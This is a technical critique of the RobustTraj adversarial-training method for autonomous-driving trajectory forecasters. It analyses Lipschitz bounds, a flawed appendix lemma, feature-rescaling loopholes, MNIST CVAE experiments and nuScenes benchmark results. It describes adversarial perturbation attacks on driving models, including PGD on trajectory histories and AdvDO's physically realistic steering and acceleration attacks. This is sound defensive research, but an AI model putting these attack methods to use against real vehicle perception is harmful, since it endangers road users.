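Neither bound covers a planner whose last step is to select one of several candidate paths. DiffusionDrive refines twenty candidate paths and picks the one with the highest score. GTRS, another planner in the study, has variants that score fixed lists of up to 16,384 paths. If every score has Lipschitz constant $L_s$ with respect to the features, the gap between two scores can shrink by at most $2L_s\|\Delta C\|$. If the top two scores differ by 0.3 and $L_s = 1$, the choice cannot change when the features move by less than 0.15.

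Bouzidi and colleagues describe a larger feature change as sufficient to switch the choice. Their derivation assumes that both scores move as far as possible in opposite directions, so it shows only that a change of this size is necessary.

When the planner switches to a different path, its output may jump from staying in the lane to leaving the road. Near a tie between paths, an arbitrarily small feature change can cause this jump, so the complete planner has no finite Lipschitz constant. Limiting how much the features change protects the planner only in scenes where the best path scores clearly higher than the others.

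### Bounding the encoder layer by layer

Every bound so far contains $L_f$, for which the layer-product bound from the background section gives an upper limit:

$$L_f \le \|W_1\| \cdot \|W_2\| \cdots \|W_n\|,$$

where $\|W_k\|$ is the largest factor by which the weight matrix of layer $k$ can stretch a vector. The nonlinear functions between the layers drop out, because common choices such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, have a constant of 1.

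The product of the layer norms can be much larger than the encoder's true Lipschitz constant. If the first layer is $\mathrm{diag}(3, 0.1)$ and the second is $\mathrm{diag}(0.1, 3)$, each has norm 3, so the product bound is 9. Together they multiply both coordinates by 0.3, so the true constant is 0.3, with or without a ReLU between the layers. The bound is thirty times too large because the second layer shrinks the direction that the first stretches most.

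*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* shows that the product is exact only if each layer's most-stretched output direction aligns, after the nonlinearity, with the direction the next layer stretches most. In trained networks these directions tend not to align. In an idealised case, where each layer has one dominant direction and these directions are random, the product is too large by a factor of about $\pi$ for each nonlinear layer, or roughly 100 ($\pi^4$) for a network with five linear layers. The paper presents this as the most a better method could gain, because real layers usually stretch several directions strongly. Its own method, SeqLip, treats each pair of neighbouring layers jointly. On the two-layer example above it would return exactly 0.3.

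Computing the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network exactly is hard because the network is linear only within a fixed pattern of units being on or off. An exact method has to find the steepest pattern that some input can produce, and a hundred units allow up to $2^{100}$ patterns. According to *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, a grid search works for up to about five inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, the exponent in the running time must grow at least in proportion to the number of inputs, even for two layers. For three layers, approximating the constant within any factor is also NP-hard, because it is already hard to tell whether the constant is zero.

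These are worst-case results, and a particular trained encoder may be easier to analyse. They help explain why a training loss would use a lower estimate that takes little compute, as the feature-distance penalty does. An upper bound holds for every input even if it is thirty times too large, but a lower estimate guarantees nothing about untested perturbations.

### Self-attention has no global constant

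Some encoders have no finite Lipschitz constant, at least when their inputs are unbounded. AgentFormer, the main model in the RobustTraj experiments, is a transformer. Transformers process a sequence with self-attention, which replaces each element with a weighted average of all the elements. The weight one element gives another increases with their dot product, computed after both are multiplied by learned matrices. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that this operation is not Lipschitz on unbounded inputs.

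The one-dimensional version of their proof is short. Let the elements be numbers $x_1, \dots, x_N$, let $a$ be the learned weight, and set $x_1 = 0$. All dot products with $x_1$ are then zero, so every element gets the same weight, $1/N$. A small change in $x_1$ shifts weight towards elements on one side. The derivative of the first output with respect to $x_1$ is

$$a \cdot \mathrm{Var}(x_1, \dots, x_N) + \frac{1}{N}.$$

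The variance is unbounded, so the derivative is too. With $a = 1$ and inputs $0$, $s$ and $-s$, the derivative is 1 for $s = 1$, 67 for $s = 10$ and 6,667 for $s = 100$.

On a bounded set of inputs the constant is finite, but it depends on how large the set is. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this restriction matters little in practice because real inputs are bounded. That holds for driving too, where every car in the scene is within sensor range. The theorem therefore shows that any finite bound must come with a stated range of inputs, not that a transformer-based forecaster is fragile. Luo and colleagues note that the known bounds grow with the size of the sequence's elements and with its length, which is greater for a busy junction than for an empty road. AgentFormer also modifies the attention weights to tell agents apart, so the theorem does not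 apply to it exactly as stated, though the same argument should work for any variant that keeps the dot products.

Local bounds can be tighter because they use the attention weights at a particular input. If nearly all the weight lies on one element, the weighted variance is close to zero, and small changes barely move the average. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) derives a bound that depends on how the weights are spread. On 5,000 photographs passed through a large vision transformer, this bound was considerably tighter than earlier ones.

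Kim and colleagues proposed a different repair, L2 attention, which computes the weights from squared distances instead of dot products and uses the same learned matrix for both elements of a pair. It is Lipschitz on all inputs, and the bound on its Euclidean constant grows roughly like $\sqrt{N}\log N$ with the sequence length $N$.

### What Lemma A.1 establishes

The appendix lemma behind RobustTraj's penalty, Lemma A.1, concerns an encoder whose Lipschitz constant has no bound during training. For any number $\eta$ and any input $X$, according to the lemma, there is a pair of a perturbation $\delta$ and a network $f$ such that

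$$\|f(X+\delta) - f(X)\| \ge \eta.$$

In the lemma, the network is chosen after $\eta$, so it can depend on $\eta$. Suppose the encoder is the simplest one, $f(x) = wx$ with one trainable weight, and $\varepsilon = 0.5$. For $\eta = 1{,}000$, $w = 2{,}000$ satisfies the lemma, because a perturbation of 0.5 then changes the feature by 1,000. Every linear layer whose weight may take any value has a suitable weight for each $\eta$, but this gives no reason to expect training to arrive at 2,000. If training stops at $w = 3$, no permitted perturbation changes the feature by more than 1.5.

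If a training run has not diverged, the network's weights are finite at every step. A network of linear layers and ReLUs therefore has a finite product bound, and a transformer has a finite Lipschitz constant on a bounded range of inputs. The constant may still rise during training, and the lemma does not limit how fast or how far.

The proof by Cao and colleagues also wrongly infers that the feature change is unbounded because its ratio to the perturbation is unbounded. The function $\sqrt{|x|}$ is a counterexample. At $x = 0$, a perturbation of 0.0001 changes it by 0.01, a ratio of 100, and smaller perturbations give larger ratios without limit. Yet no perturbation up to 0.5 changes it by more than about 0.71. The lemma's conclusion holds for ordinary networks only because their weights can be scaled up freely, as in the example with $w$.

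That same scaling weakens the inference that large feature changes make features uninformative. At $w = 2{,}000$, the attack moves the feature by up to 1,000, but two cars 10 metres apart have features 20,000 apart. The decoder can divide by 2,000 and recover the same feature it had at $w = 1$. Noise harms the decoder when it is large relative to the differences between real histories, and the lemma does not bound their ratio. Supporting the argument would require tracking that ratio throughout adversarial training.

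### An average over samples is not a maximum

Even a very small penalty does not bound the encoder's Lipschitz constant. The constant is the largest ratio of feature distance to input distance over all pairs of distinct inputs, whereas training lowers an average that includes only one feature distance per scene. Suppose that the attack moves the features by 0.1 in 999 of 1,000 scenes and by 20 in the remaining scene. The average is only 0.12, but an attacker would pick the scene where the features move by 20.

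The mean distance limits how many scenes can have a large distance. If the mean is 0.12, at most 12% of the scenes can have a distance of 1 or more. With enough held-out scenes, a similar bound would hold for new scenes drawn from the same traffic. However, it would hold only for the perturbations that the search returned, and it would not cover scenes that a hostile driver chooses, because those are not drawn at random.

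The lane-position encoder from the background section has the same problem. Its slope is 20 between 1 and 1.1 metres from the centre of the lane and 0.5 elsewhere. If every car in the training data drives within half a metre of the centre and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the feature distance never exceeds 0.25, and the penalty does nothing to flatten the steep section.

Penalising the worst scene in each batch instead of the average over scenes would help with rare failures, but it would still cover only sampled scenes. A guaranteed bound requires either an upper limit on how much the encoder can amplify input changes anywhere in the neighbourhood of an input, or a constraint built into the layers, such as spectral normalisation, which caps the norm of each weight matrix.

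### The perturbation targets the forecast

The two-position encoder in the previous section showed that the perturbation PGD selects may not move the features furthest. The shortfall can be much larger than in that example. Suppose an encoder computes two features from a car's last two positions, $x_1$ and $x_2$: the distance travelled, $x_2 - x_1$, and a location feature, $10(x_1 + x_2)$. Suppose also that the decoder currently forecasts only how far the car will travel from its present position, and so uses only the first feature.

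With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the most harmful perturbation is $(-0.5, 0.5)$ or its opposite. It changes the first feature by 1 and does not change the second, so the penalty is 1. The perturbation $(0.5, 0.5)$ changes the second feature by 10 and does not change the first. The largest possible feature change is thus ten times the change the penalty measures.

The discrepancy is harmless for this decoder, so one could defend RobustTraj's choice. An encoder has to respond to some changes in its input, and it makes sense to suppress only the responses that currently make forecasts worse. This defence fails if the decoder later starts to use the location feature, or if an engineer trains a new decoder on the same encoder, because the low penalty does not carry over to either case.

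In *ALMA*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and Ntoutsi (2025) describe a further difficulty with attacks on the output, which they study in autoencoders. The gradient has to pass back through the decoder to reach the encoder. If a decoder layer shrinks some directions almost to nothing, it also shrinks the gradient along them, and the search may settle on a mild perturbation when a much worse one exists. They therefore maximise the product of the output change and the change in the latent code, which keeps a usable gradient from the encoder. If the gradient shrinks this way in a trajectory model, both the adversarial loss and the penalty would be computed at too weak a perturbation.

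The direct remedy is to compute the penalty at a perturbation from the context attack, which maximises the feature distance. The extra passes would run through the encoder only, so they would take less compute than passes through the whole model. PGD would still give only a lower bound on the largest feature change in the neighbourhood. Recovering an upper bound requires a method that covers every perturbation, not only those PGD tries.

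### Shrinking the features changes the penalty and nothing else

The loosest connection between the penalty and robustness comes from the scale of the features. Multiply the encoder's output by a positive number $c$, and let every network that receives the features divide by $c$ first:

$$f'(X) = c\,f(X), \qquad g'(Z, C) = g(Z, C/c), \qquad \mu'(C) = \mu(C/c), \qquad \sigma'(C) = \sigma(C/c).$$

If the extra network that a CVAE needs in training also receives the features, it divides them by $c$ too. The new model gives the same forecast as the old one for every history and every code. Both prediction losses stay the same, and so does the attack, since it depends only on forecasts. But the penalty is $c$ times its old value.

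Suppose the encoder is $C = 4x$ and the forecast is $0.5\,C$, or $2x$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the penalty is 2. Scaling the encoder by $c = 0.1$ and the decoder by $1/c$ gives $C = 0.4x$ and a forecast of $5\,C$. The penalty falls to 0.2, but the forecast is still $2x$. The encoder's Lipschitz constant has fallen from 4 to 0.4 and the decoder's has risen from 0.5 to 5, so their product, which bounds the forecast's Lipschitz constant, is still 2. The CVAE bound is also unchanged, because $L_f$ shrinks by the factor $c$ while $L_C$, $L_\mu$ and $L_\sigma$ each grow by $1/c$.

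Real networks can make this change easily, because a linear layer on each side of the features can absorb the factor. A smaller $c$ always gives a lower total loss, however small $c$ already is. Training may still not shrink the features much, because the encoder and decoder have to change together, training runs are finite, and weight decay, if used, penalises the decoder's growing weights. To check how much of a falling penalty comes from shrinking, one can divide the feature distance by the typical distance between the features of different clean scenes. In the example, two cars 10 metres apart have features 40 apart before the change and 4 apart after it, and the ratio is 0.05 both times.

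Rescaling changes no forecast, so it cannot lower the robust error. If a model trained with the penalty does better under attack than the same model trained without it, the penalty must have done more than shrink the features.

Requiring each feature to have a variance of 1 across the training scenes would fix the feature scale and remove this freedom. Forcing every feature vector to have length 1 would not be enough, because an encoder could add a constant feature of 100 next to an informative feature $h$ that stays near 1. Scaled to unit length, the pair is roughly $(1, h/100)$, and the decoder can multiply the second number by 100. The variance requirement rules this out because a constant feature has zero variance. Penalising the ratio from the previous check instead of the raw distance would also remove any benefit from uniform shrinking.

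Another option is to add noise of a fixed size to the features during training. If the encoder shrank the features, the decoder would have to magnify the noise along with the signal, and the prediction loss would rise. Consistent with this, *Variational Autoencoders* (2021) reports that, in models that already add noise to their codes, the trained decoders had smaller Lipschitz constants when the fixed noise level was larger.

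One could also penalise the distance between the clean and attacked forecasts, computed with the same random codes. Rescaling would then no longer lower the loss, because it leaves both forecasts unchanged. This penalty would act on the decoder as well as the encoder, and it would let the features change freely wherever the decoder ignores them.

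## A toy experiment: generators trained on noisy conditions ignore them

The case for the penalty rests on the claim that a generator trained on noisy conditions produces plausible outputs unrelated to those conditions. Cao and colleagues tested this claim on MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, where anyone can see whether an output fits its condition.

### Completing a digit from one quarter

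The condition $X$ is the top-left quarter of a digit, and a CVAE generates the other three quarters. *Learning Structured Output Representation using Deep Conditional Generative Models* (Sohn, Yan and Lee, 2015) introduced both the CVAE and this kind of task. Cao and colleagues trained models on clean quarters, on quarters with salt-and-pepper noise (which turns random pixels black or white), and on quarters with adversarial perturbations. The parameter $p$ sets the amount of salt-and-pepper noise, presumably the share of pixels it replaces, and $\varepsilon$ limits the adversarial change to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

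The experiment used a small trained classifier, which recognises 99% of MNIST digits, to measure how much the outputs still depended on the condition. For each of the 10,000 test images, the CVAE generated ten completions of the top-left quarter, and the classifier computed its confidence that each one showed the original digit. The score is the average of these confidences. If the quarter came from a 7 and the confidences in "7" for three completions were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, their average would be 0.6.

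A model that ignored the quarter would produce the right digit about one time in ten, so its score would be near 0.1. Even a very good model would score below 1, because the top-left quarter of a 4 can look like that of a 9. Sohn and colleagues' CVAE, trained on clean quarters, turned some 4s into 9s and some 3s into 5s.

The score fell as either kind of noise increased. At $p = 0.9$, the model generated similar images for every quarter when the random code stayed the same. Adversarial noise with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, which changes each pixel by at most a tenth of the range, was enough to make the model ignore its condition. Cao and colleagues conclude that noise in the condition makes a conditional generator behave like an unconditional one, to a degree that depends on the noise level.

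Their sample images are weaker evidence than the score because each row uses one fixed code $Z$ for all the quarters. If the CVAE's prior depends on the condition, the quarter can determine the digit through the choice of code, and fixing the code prevents this. A row would then show identical digits even in a model that uses its condition. The score avoids this problem as long as each code comes, as usual, from the prior for its own quarter.

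### Why a generator discounts a noisy condition

A regression with one variable shows the mechanism. Suppose a model has to predict a number $X$, with mean 0 and variance 1, but observes only $X + N$, where $N$ is independent noise with variance 3. The linear predictor $b(X+N)$ has a mean squared error of

$$(1-b)^2 + 3b^2,$$

which is lowest at $b = 1/(1+3) = 0.25$. The best predictor discounts three quarters of what it observes, because three quarters of the variance is noise. Its error is 0.75, against 1 for always predicting zero. With noise variance $s^2$ the best coefficient is $1/(1+s^2)$, which approaches zero as the noise grows but never reaches it.

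During training, a CVAE's decoder can also get the digit's identity from the code, because the extra network that produces the code sees the true output. Putting the digit's identity in the code moves the code away from the prior and raises the loss, so when the quarter is clean, the loss is lower if the decoder gets the digit from the quarter. The noisier the quarter, the more the decoder relies on the code to identify the digit. When the trained model generates an image, the digit is random because the code is random.

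Given a clean $X$, the predictor above still outputs $0.25X$ and has an error of 0.5625, while one trained on clean data would make no error. Cao and colleagues do not specify whether the test quarters were clean or noisy, which affects how the digit score should be interpreted. Some loss is unavoidable if the quarters were noisy, but all of it comes from training if they were clean.

At $p = 0.9$ no training method could have achieved much, and a generator is right to largely ignore the condition. Only about 20 of the 196 pixels in a quarter keep their value, and nothing indicates which ones. In a purely black-and-white quarter, each pixel would be correct with probability 0.55, barely better than chance. The noisy quarter could then carry at most about 1.4 bits, while identifying one of ten equally likely digits takes 3.3 bits.

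### Why adversarial noise of 0.1 is a different case

An attacker chooses the perturbation with the input, the target and the model in view, so adversarial noise is not independent of any of them. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, worked out what this does to a linear model. With one input, an attack of size $\varepsilon$ raises the absolute error of the prediction $bx$ by exactly $\varepsilon|b|$, so adversarial training minimises the average of

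$$\big(|y - bx| + \varepsilon |b|\big)^2.$$

Suppose $X$ is $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability and the target is $X$ itself. For a coefficient $b$ between 0 and 1, the loss under an attack of size $\varepsilon$ is $(1 - b + \varepsilon b)^2$. The best coefficient is 1 if $\varepsilon$ is below 1 and 0 if $\varepsilon$ is above 1. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.9 would reduce the coefficient to 0.55, while an attack with $\varepsilon = 0.9$ leaves it at 1. The noise in the earlier example had a standard deviation of 1.73 and reduced the coefficient to 0.25, but an attack with $\varepsilon = 1.73$ reduces it to 0. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that linear regression always has such a threshold, beyond which the best model ignores its input.

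In this example, the threshold is the point at which the attacker can move both values of $X$ to zero. For black and white pixels, the threshold is $\varepsilon = 0.5$, and Mądry and colleagues note that beyond it an attacker can turn any image uniformly grey. According to *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019), about 82% of MNIST pixels are close to 0 and 8% are close to 1, so rounding every pixel to black or white would undo most of an attack with a bound of 0.1, which is far below the threshold. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) reports that a simple thresholding layer gave nearly state-of-the-art robustness at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives about 0.5 as the limit of this defence. Even without an added layer, the best MNIST classifier of Mądry and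 colleagues was 89.3% accurate under their strongest attack at $\varepsilon = 0.3$.

These classifiers were given whole digits, but rounding also works on a quarter of a digit. So at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attacked quarter probably still contained most of its information about the digit, and the CVAE did not use it.

One possible reason is that the encoder added up raw pixel values. Suppose the target is $-1$ or $+1$, and each of 100 pixels has the value $-0.5$ or $+0.5$, with the same sign as the target 60% of the time, independently of the others. For each unit of weight, a pixel moves a linear prediction towards the target by $0.5 \times (0.6 - 0.4) = 0.1$ on average, and the attacker can move it back by $\varepsilon$. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.1, the attacker can cancel this average gain, so the best linear predictor ignores all 100 pixels. But an attack of size 0.1 doesn't change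 any pixel's sign, so a majority vote over the signs would still be right about 97% of the time.

If something similar happened in the CVAE, a better encoder could have made the condition usable, which supports part of the argument for the penalty. The rounding encoder is flat near 0 and 1 and very steep around 0.5. A cap on the global Lipschitz constant would rule out this encoder, but the feature-distance penalty would not, because attacks on nearly black or white pixels leave its features unchanged.

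### Capacity and leaked labels

The network may also have been too small. On MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, Mądry and colleagues found that small classifiers trained against PGD predicted the same digit for every image, although ordinary training at the same size gave an accurate classifier. Larger networks did not have this problem. If the CVAE failed for the same reason, a larger network would make use of the condition even without a penalty term.

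A weak training attack could have a similar effect. The attacker uses the true output to choose the perturbation, so the perturbation can reveal that output. Mądry and colleagues saw networks overfit to single-step attacks in this way and then perform poorly on clean images. A CVAE that relied on perturbations to predict the output would score low on clean quarters, however stable its features were.

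### Condition noise in later generators

Later research on diffusion models found the same loss of conditioning. Chen, Dobbie and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Learning of Diffusion Models with Extremely Noisy Conditions*, trained models to generate CIFAR10 photographs from class labels after replacing a share of the labels with random wrong ones. They measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better models. They computed it over all classes together and for each class separately. The class-wise FID rises if the model generates cats when the label is "ship", because it compares those images only with real ships.

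| Wrong labels in training | Overall FID, standard model | Class-wise FID, standard model | Class-wise FID, with their remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.92 | 10.23 | – |
| 20% | 2.00 | 16.21 | 10.24 |
| 40% | 2.07 | 30.45 | 10.64 |
| 60% | 3.67 | 51.69 | 33.53 |
| 80% | 5.84 | 79.42 | 68.39 |

With 40% of the labels wrong, the overall FID barely changed but the class-wise FID tripled. The images still looked realistic, but many no longer matched their labels, as with the digits.

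The remedy replaces each label with an estimate that the model refines during training, using the photograph as evidence. When the condition is a camera image, it also trains the encoder to reduce the squared distance between its features and the refined estimate. This resembles the feature-distance penalty, but that penalty does not pull features towards a refined estimate. On Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, the score rose from 76.6 to 80.3 with camera distortion in 20% of cases. With distortion in 80%, it rose from 68.5 to 71.8, a gain no larger than the stated uncertainty. The refined estimates draw on the correct output, which is available only in training, so these gains do not show that a smoother encoder can recover lost information.

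Mild noise can help. In *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained more than 50 image generators and found that corrupting up to 7.5% of the labels or captions improved the quality and variety of the images, while heavier corruption tended to reverse the gain. Deliberately perturbing the features of the condition also helped. Sohn and colleagues had earlier found a similar benefit in CVAEs that outline birds in photographs, where blanking out a random square of each training photograph raised the overlap with the true outlines from 83.5% to 84.5%. The conclusion Cao and colleagues draw from the digits therefore holds for heavy noise but not for all noise.

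The loss function matters too. *Robustness of Conditional GANs to Noisy Labels* (2018) proves that, under certain assumptions, a GAN trained on noisy labels with a suitable loss recovers the outputs that belong to the clean labels. This helps if only the training conditions are noisy, but an attacked trajectory model also receives perturbed histories after training. *Noise Your Prompt* (2026) adds noise to the prompts of diffusion language models but keeps some training prompts clean, so that training does not differ too much from use. The clean-data loss in RobustTraj has a similar purpose.

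### From the digits to the penalty

Cao and colleagues infer from the digit experiment that training should limit $\|f(X+\delta) - f(X)\|$ to reduce the noise. But their description of the experiment includes no model trained with the penalty and no measurement of how far the features moved.

The inference fails for independent noise. In the regression example, an encoder $f(x) = 0.01x$ makes every change in the features a hundred times smaller, but the decoder's best prediction is still a quarter of the noisy value and its error is still 0.75. No encoder can restore information that the noise has removed from the input.

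With adversarial noise of 0.1, the penalty could help, because the condition probably still contains most of its information. It could also make the model ignore the condition even more, because constant features bring the penalty to zero, and a model that already gets little from its condition would lose little accuracy if its features became constant.

One could test this by training the same CVAE at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ with and without the penalty, keeping everything else the same, and scoring both versions on clean and attacked quarters. Repeating the training from several random initialisations would show whether any difference was due to chance. Dividing the feature distance by the typical distance between the features of different digits would ensure that a smaller distance didn't just reflect a shrinking of all the features.

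Two more models would help separate the explanations. If capacity was the problem, a larger CVAE without the penalty should use its condition again. A CVAE that rounds its pixels first would show how much a well-chosen encoder can recover. If the penalty brought the score close to the rounding model's and the larger network did not, unstable features would be the likely cause of the collapse. Cao and colleagues compared models with and without the penalty only on driving data, where the displacement error does not measure how much a forecast depends on the observed history.

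## Driving benchmarks: what the penalty adds to adversarial training

On driving data, adding the feature-distance penalty lowered a forecaster's clean error by about 10% but its robust error by only 2 or 3%. The full RobustTraj method did far better under attack, mainly because it trains against a stronger attack than ordinary adversarial training does.

### The main comparison

Cao and colleagues tested RobustTraj on nuScenes with three models. AgentFormer is the most accurate. Mini-AgentFormer drops the map and one of AgentFormer's two transformer layers, which makes adversarial training faster. Social-GAN is an older conditional GAN. The perturbation bound was 0.5 or 1 metre, and all errors are for the best of five samples.

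RobustTraj was compared with naive adversarial training, which has none of RobustTraj's additions and whose attack depends on randomly drawn latent codes. It was also compared with defences proposed by Zhang and colleagues that need less computation. Data augmentation adds attacked histories to the training data. Smoothing evens out the histories, either during training or only at test time, and can be limited to histories that a detector flags as suspicious.

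These are the results for AgentFormer, in metres. Where there are two clean errors, they belong to the versions for 0.5 and 1 metre.

| Defence | Clean ADE | Robust ADE, 0.5 m | Robust ADE, 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 1.86 | 5.09 | 8.57 |
| Naive adversarial training | 2.52 / 2.56 | 3.81 | 6.81 |
| Augmentation | 2.10 / 2.08 | 4.35 | 7.22 |
| Smoothing in training | 2.11 / 2.13 | 4.19 | 6.79 |
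| Smoothing at test time | 2.40 / 2.41 | 4.43 | 7.44 |
| Augmentation and smoothing in training | 2.17 / 2.13 | 4.14 | 6.62 |
| Detection and smoothing at test time | 2.08 / 2.03 | 4.45 | 7.59 |
| RobustTraj | 1.91 / 1.95 | 2.73 | 2.86 |

RobustTraj had the lowest robust and clean errors of all the defences, also for the other two models. For Social-GAN, it reduced the robust ADE at 1 metre from 20.15 to 6.94. But many attacks still succeeded. At 1 metre, AgentFormer's miss rate was 51% with RobustTraj, while the ordinary model's was 88% under attack and 29% on clean data.

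Some of Cao and colleagues' percentages do not match their own figures. They are right that RobustTraj lowers AgentFormer's robust ADE by 46% at 0.5 metres and raises its clean ADE by about 3%. They also write that RobustTraj is 45% more robust at 1 metre than the best earlier defence, but their figures of 6.62 and 2.86 give a 57% reduction. Their claim of 9% better clean accuracy holds against that same defence, but the earlier defence with the lowest clean error had an error of 2.03 metres, only 4% above RobustTraj's.

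Another figure in the abstract is a 21% improvement over existing methods under attack. In the main comparison, the method beats the best competitor by at least 26% on each of the three models. The 21% may come from AgentFormer's results under a weaker attack, where the error falls by that much, from 2.72 to 2.14. Cao and colleagues keep the same figures in the abstract of the published conference version. Both mismatched percentages understate the method's advantage.

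### How five samples help

The low robust errors probably depend in part on best-of-five scoring. Suppose two cars drive along a straight road, one at 10 metres per second and the other at 12.67. Their last four positions, half a second apart, are

$$(-15,\; -10,\; -5,\; 0) \quad\text{and}\quad (-17,\; -10.67,\; -4.33,\; 2).$$

An attacker who moves each position by at most 1 metre can turn either history into $(-16, -10.33, -4.67, 1)$. A model with no other information about the two cars must treat them alike. If each car keeps its speed, their true positions over the next six seconds are 10.67 metres apart on average, so a single forecast must have an ADE of at least 5.3 metres for one of them.

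Mini-AgentFormer had a robust ADE of only 3.82 metres at this bound, without a map for extra clues. Real traffic differs from this example, and other vehicles may help indicate a car's speed. But a model scored on the best of its five samples can simply cover a range of speeds.

The example also suggests that smoothing did poorly because the attacked history describes a car moving at constant speed, which leaves nothing to smooth out. Cao and colleagues say more generally that these defences are less effective when the attacker takes them into account.

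### What each component contributes

To separate the effects of RobustTraj's components, Cao and colleagues added them one at a time to mini-AgentFormer:

| Training of mini-AgentFormer | Clean ADE | Robust ADE, 0.5 m | Robust ADE, 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.05 | 6.86 | 11.53 |
| Naive adversarial training | 2.75 / 2.78 | 5.44 | 9.20 |
| Deterministic attack | 2.61 / 2.55 | 3.88 | 4.35 |
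| … with the penalty | 2.29 / 2.31 | 3.76 | 4.28 |
| … with the penalty and the clean loss | 2.23 / 2.19 | 3.71 | 3.83 |
| … with both and the extra trajectories | 2.14 / 2.11 | 3.69 | 3.82 |

At 1 metre, the complete method has a robust ADE 7.71 metres lower than ordinary training. Naive adversarial training accounts for 2.33 metres of this reduction, and switching to the deterministic attack accounts for another 4.85. The penalty contributes a further 0.07 metres, the clean loss 0.45 and the bicycle-model trajectories 0.01. At 0.5 metres, the penalty contributes only 0.12 metres of the 3.17-metre reduction.

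The test also uses the deterministic attack, but that is unlikely to be the main reason training against it works so well. Cao and colleagues also trained models against the latent attack and the context attack, which target parts of the model and don't match the test. These models had robust errors at 1 metre of 4.71 and 4.78 metres, about half the 9.20 metres of naive adversarial training. Both attacks, like the deterministic attack, avoid random codes, so the benefit seems to come from removing the randomness.

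The penalty makes a bigger difference on clean histories. Training against the deterministic attack at 0.5 metres raised the clean ADE from 2.05 to 2.61. Adding the penalty lowered it to 2.29, recovering more than half of the lost accuracy. At 1 metre, the penalty recovered about half.

The penalty may be substituting for the clean loss. Without either term, the model trains only on attacked histories. When the penalty alone is added, it is the only term that involves the clean history, and it pulls the clean features towards the attacked ones, which the decoder has learned to forecast from. This explanation is simpler than that of Cao and colleagues, who take the result as evidence that the penalty stabilises training.

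The comparison doesn't include a model with the clean loss but without the penalty, which would help to decide between these explanations. If that model's clean ADE at 0.5 metres were also about 2.23, the penalty would add nothing to clean accuracy once the clean loss is included, whereas a clearly higher ADE would mean that it does add something. RobustTraj always uses both, so this model is the one to compare it with when deciding whether to include the penalty. Cao and colleagues ran the component tests only on mini-AgentFormer, so the penalty's contribution to the results for AgentFormer and Social-GAN is unknown.

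The results give a single figure for each configuration, with no repeated runs from different random starting weights. The gains in robust error, 0.12 and 0.07 metres, are small enough to be due to chance. With the deterministic attack alone, the model trained at the larger bound had the lower clean error, 2.55 against 2.61, although a stronger training attack would normally reduce accuracy more. This suggests that differences of several centimetres can arise by chance. Changing the penalty's weight $\beta$ by a factor of a thousand also changed the robust ADE by no more than 0.15 metres, with no clear trend. The gains in clean error, 0.32 and 0.24 metres, are harder to attribute to chance.

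*STEP* shows that single runs of trajectory models can be misleading. It trained four predictors (AgentFormer was not among them) nine times each, with different random starts and different splits of the data. In a single run, FJMP looked better than Wayformer at forecasting whole scenes, but over the nine runs either could come out ahead. The spread of results was consistently wide for AutoBot and narrow for Wayformer.

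Cao and colleagues also report no feature distances or Lipschitz constants for their trained models, so readers cannot tell whether the encoder became less sensitive to perturbations.

### Attacks that a car could drive

Cao and colleagues repeated the test with the more constrained attack of Zhang and colleagues, and most of the defences compared much less favourably with ordinary training. The ordinary AgentFormer had a robust ADE of 2.62 metres for perturbations of up to 0.5 metres and 3.34 metres for perturbations of up to 1 metre. Naive adversarial training raised these errors to 2.86 and 3.52 metres because its higher clean error outweighed the protection, and augmentation combined with smoothing also raised them. RobustTraj still lowered them, to 2.14 and 2.21 metres. Its improvement at the 1-metre limit was 1.13 metres, compared with 5.71 metres under the unconstrained attack.

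The *CoRL'22 RobustTraj Rebuttal* cites these results as evidence that the method withstands attacks that are possible on a real road. In *AdvDO*, a companion study, Cao and colleagues question how realistic this attack is, because its limits come from dataset statistics and the highest acceleration in nuScenes is over 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can manage. When they attacked AgentFormer this way, 10% of the resulting histories had curves too sharp for a car. With realistic limits, the same search raised AgentFormer's ADE only from 1.83 to 1.88 metres.

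Their own attack stays within realistic limits and does far more damage. Positions half a second apart are too sparse for good estimates of acceleration and curvature, so the attack first reconstructs a dense path through them with a bicycle model. PGD then changes the car's acceleration and steering instead of its positions. Further loss terms keep the new path close to the original, with a tolerance of 1 metre, and away from other vehicles. Five licensed drivers reviewed a sample of 50 such paths and judged that only about 4% broke traffic rules.

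This attack raised AgentFormer's ADE to 3.39 metres and the share of forecasts that leave the road from 4.7% to 10.4%. A variant that could alter the car's past states but not its present one raised the ADE to just 2.23 metres. Most of the damage therefore came from changes to the car's latest position and motion, which any useful forecaster must use.

*AdvDO* also used standard adversarial training, without a feature penalty. Training on its own attack reduced AgentFormer's ADE under that attack from 3.39 to 2.54 metres, while training on Zhang and colleagues' search reduced it only to 2.81. The model trained on the *AdvDO* attack also did better against Zhang and colleagues' search, at 2.42 metres compared with 2.72, so its advantage does not come only from being tested on the attack it was trained on. However, an undefended model did better than both against that search, at 2.34 metres.

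*AdvDO*'s headline claim is that training improved robustness by 54%. This matches the reduction in added error, since training removed 0.85 of the 1.56 metres that the attack added. Total error under attack fell by 25%. RobustTraj's 46% refers to total error, so it is not comparable with the 54%. On the *AdvDO* measure, RobustTraj's figure would be 73%.

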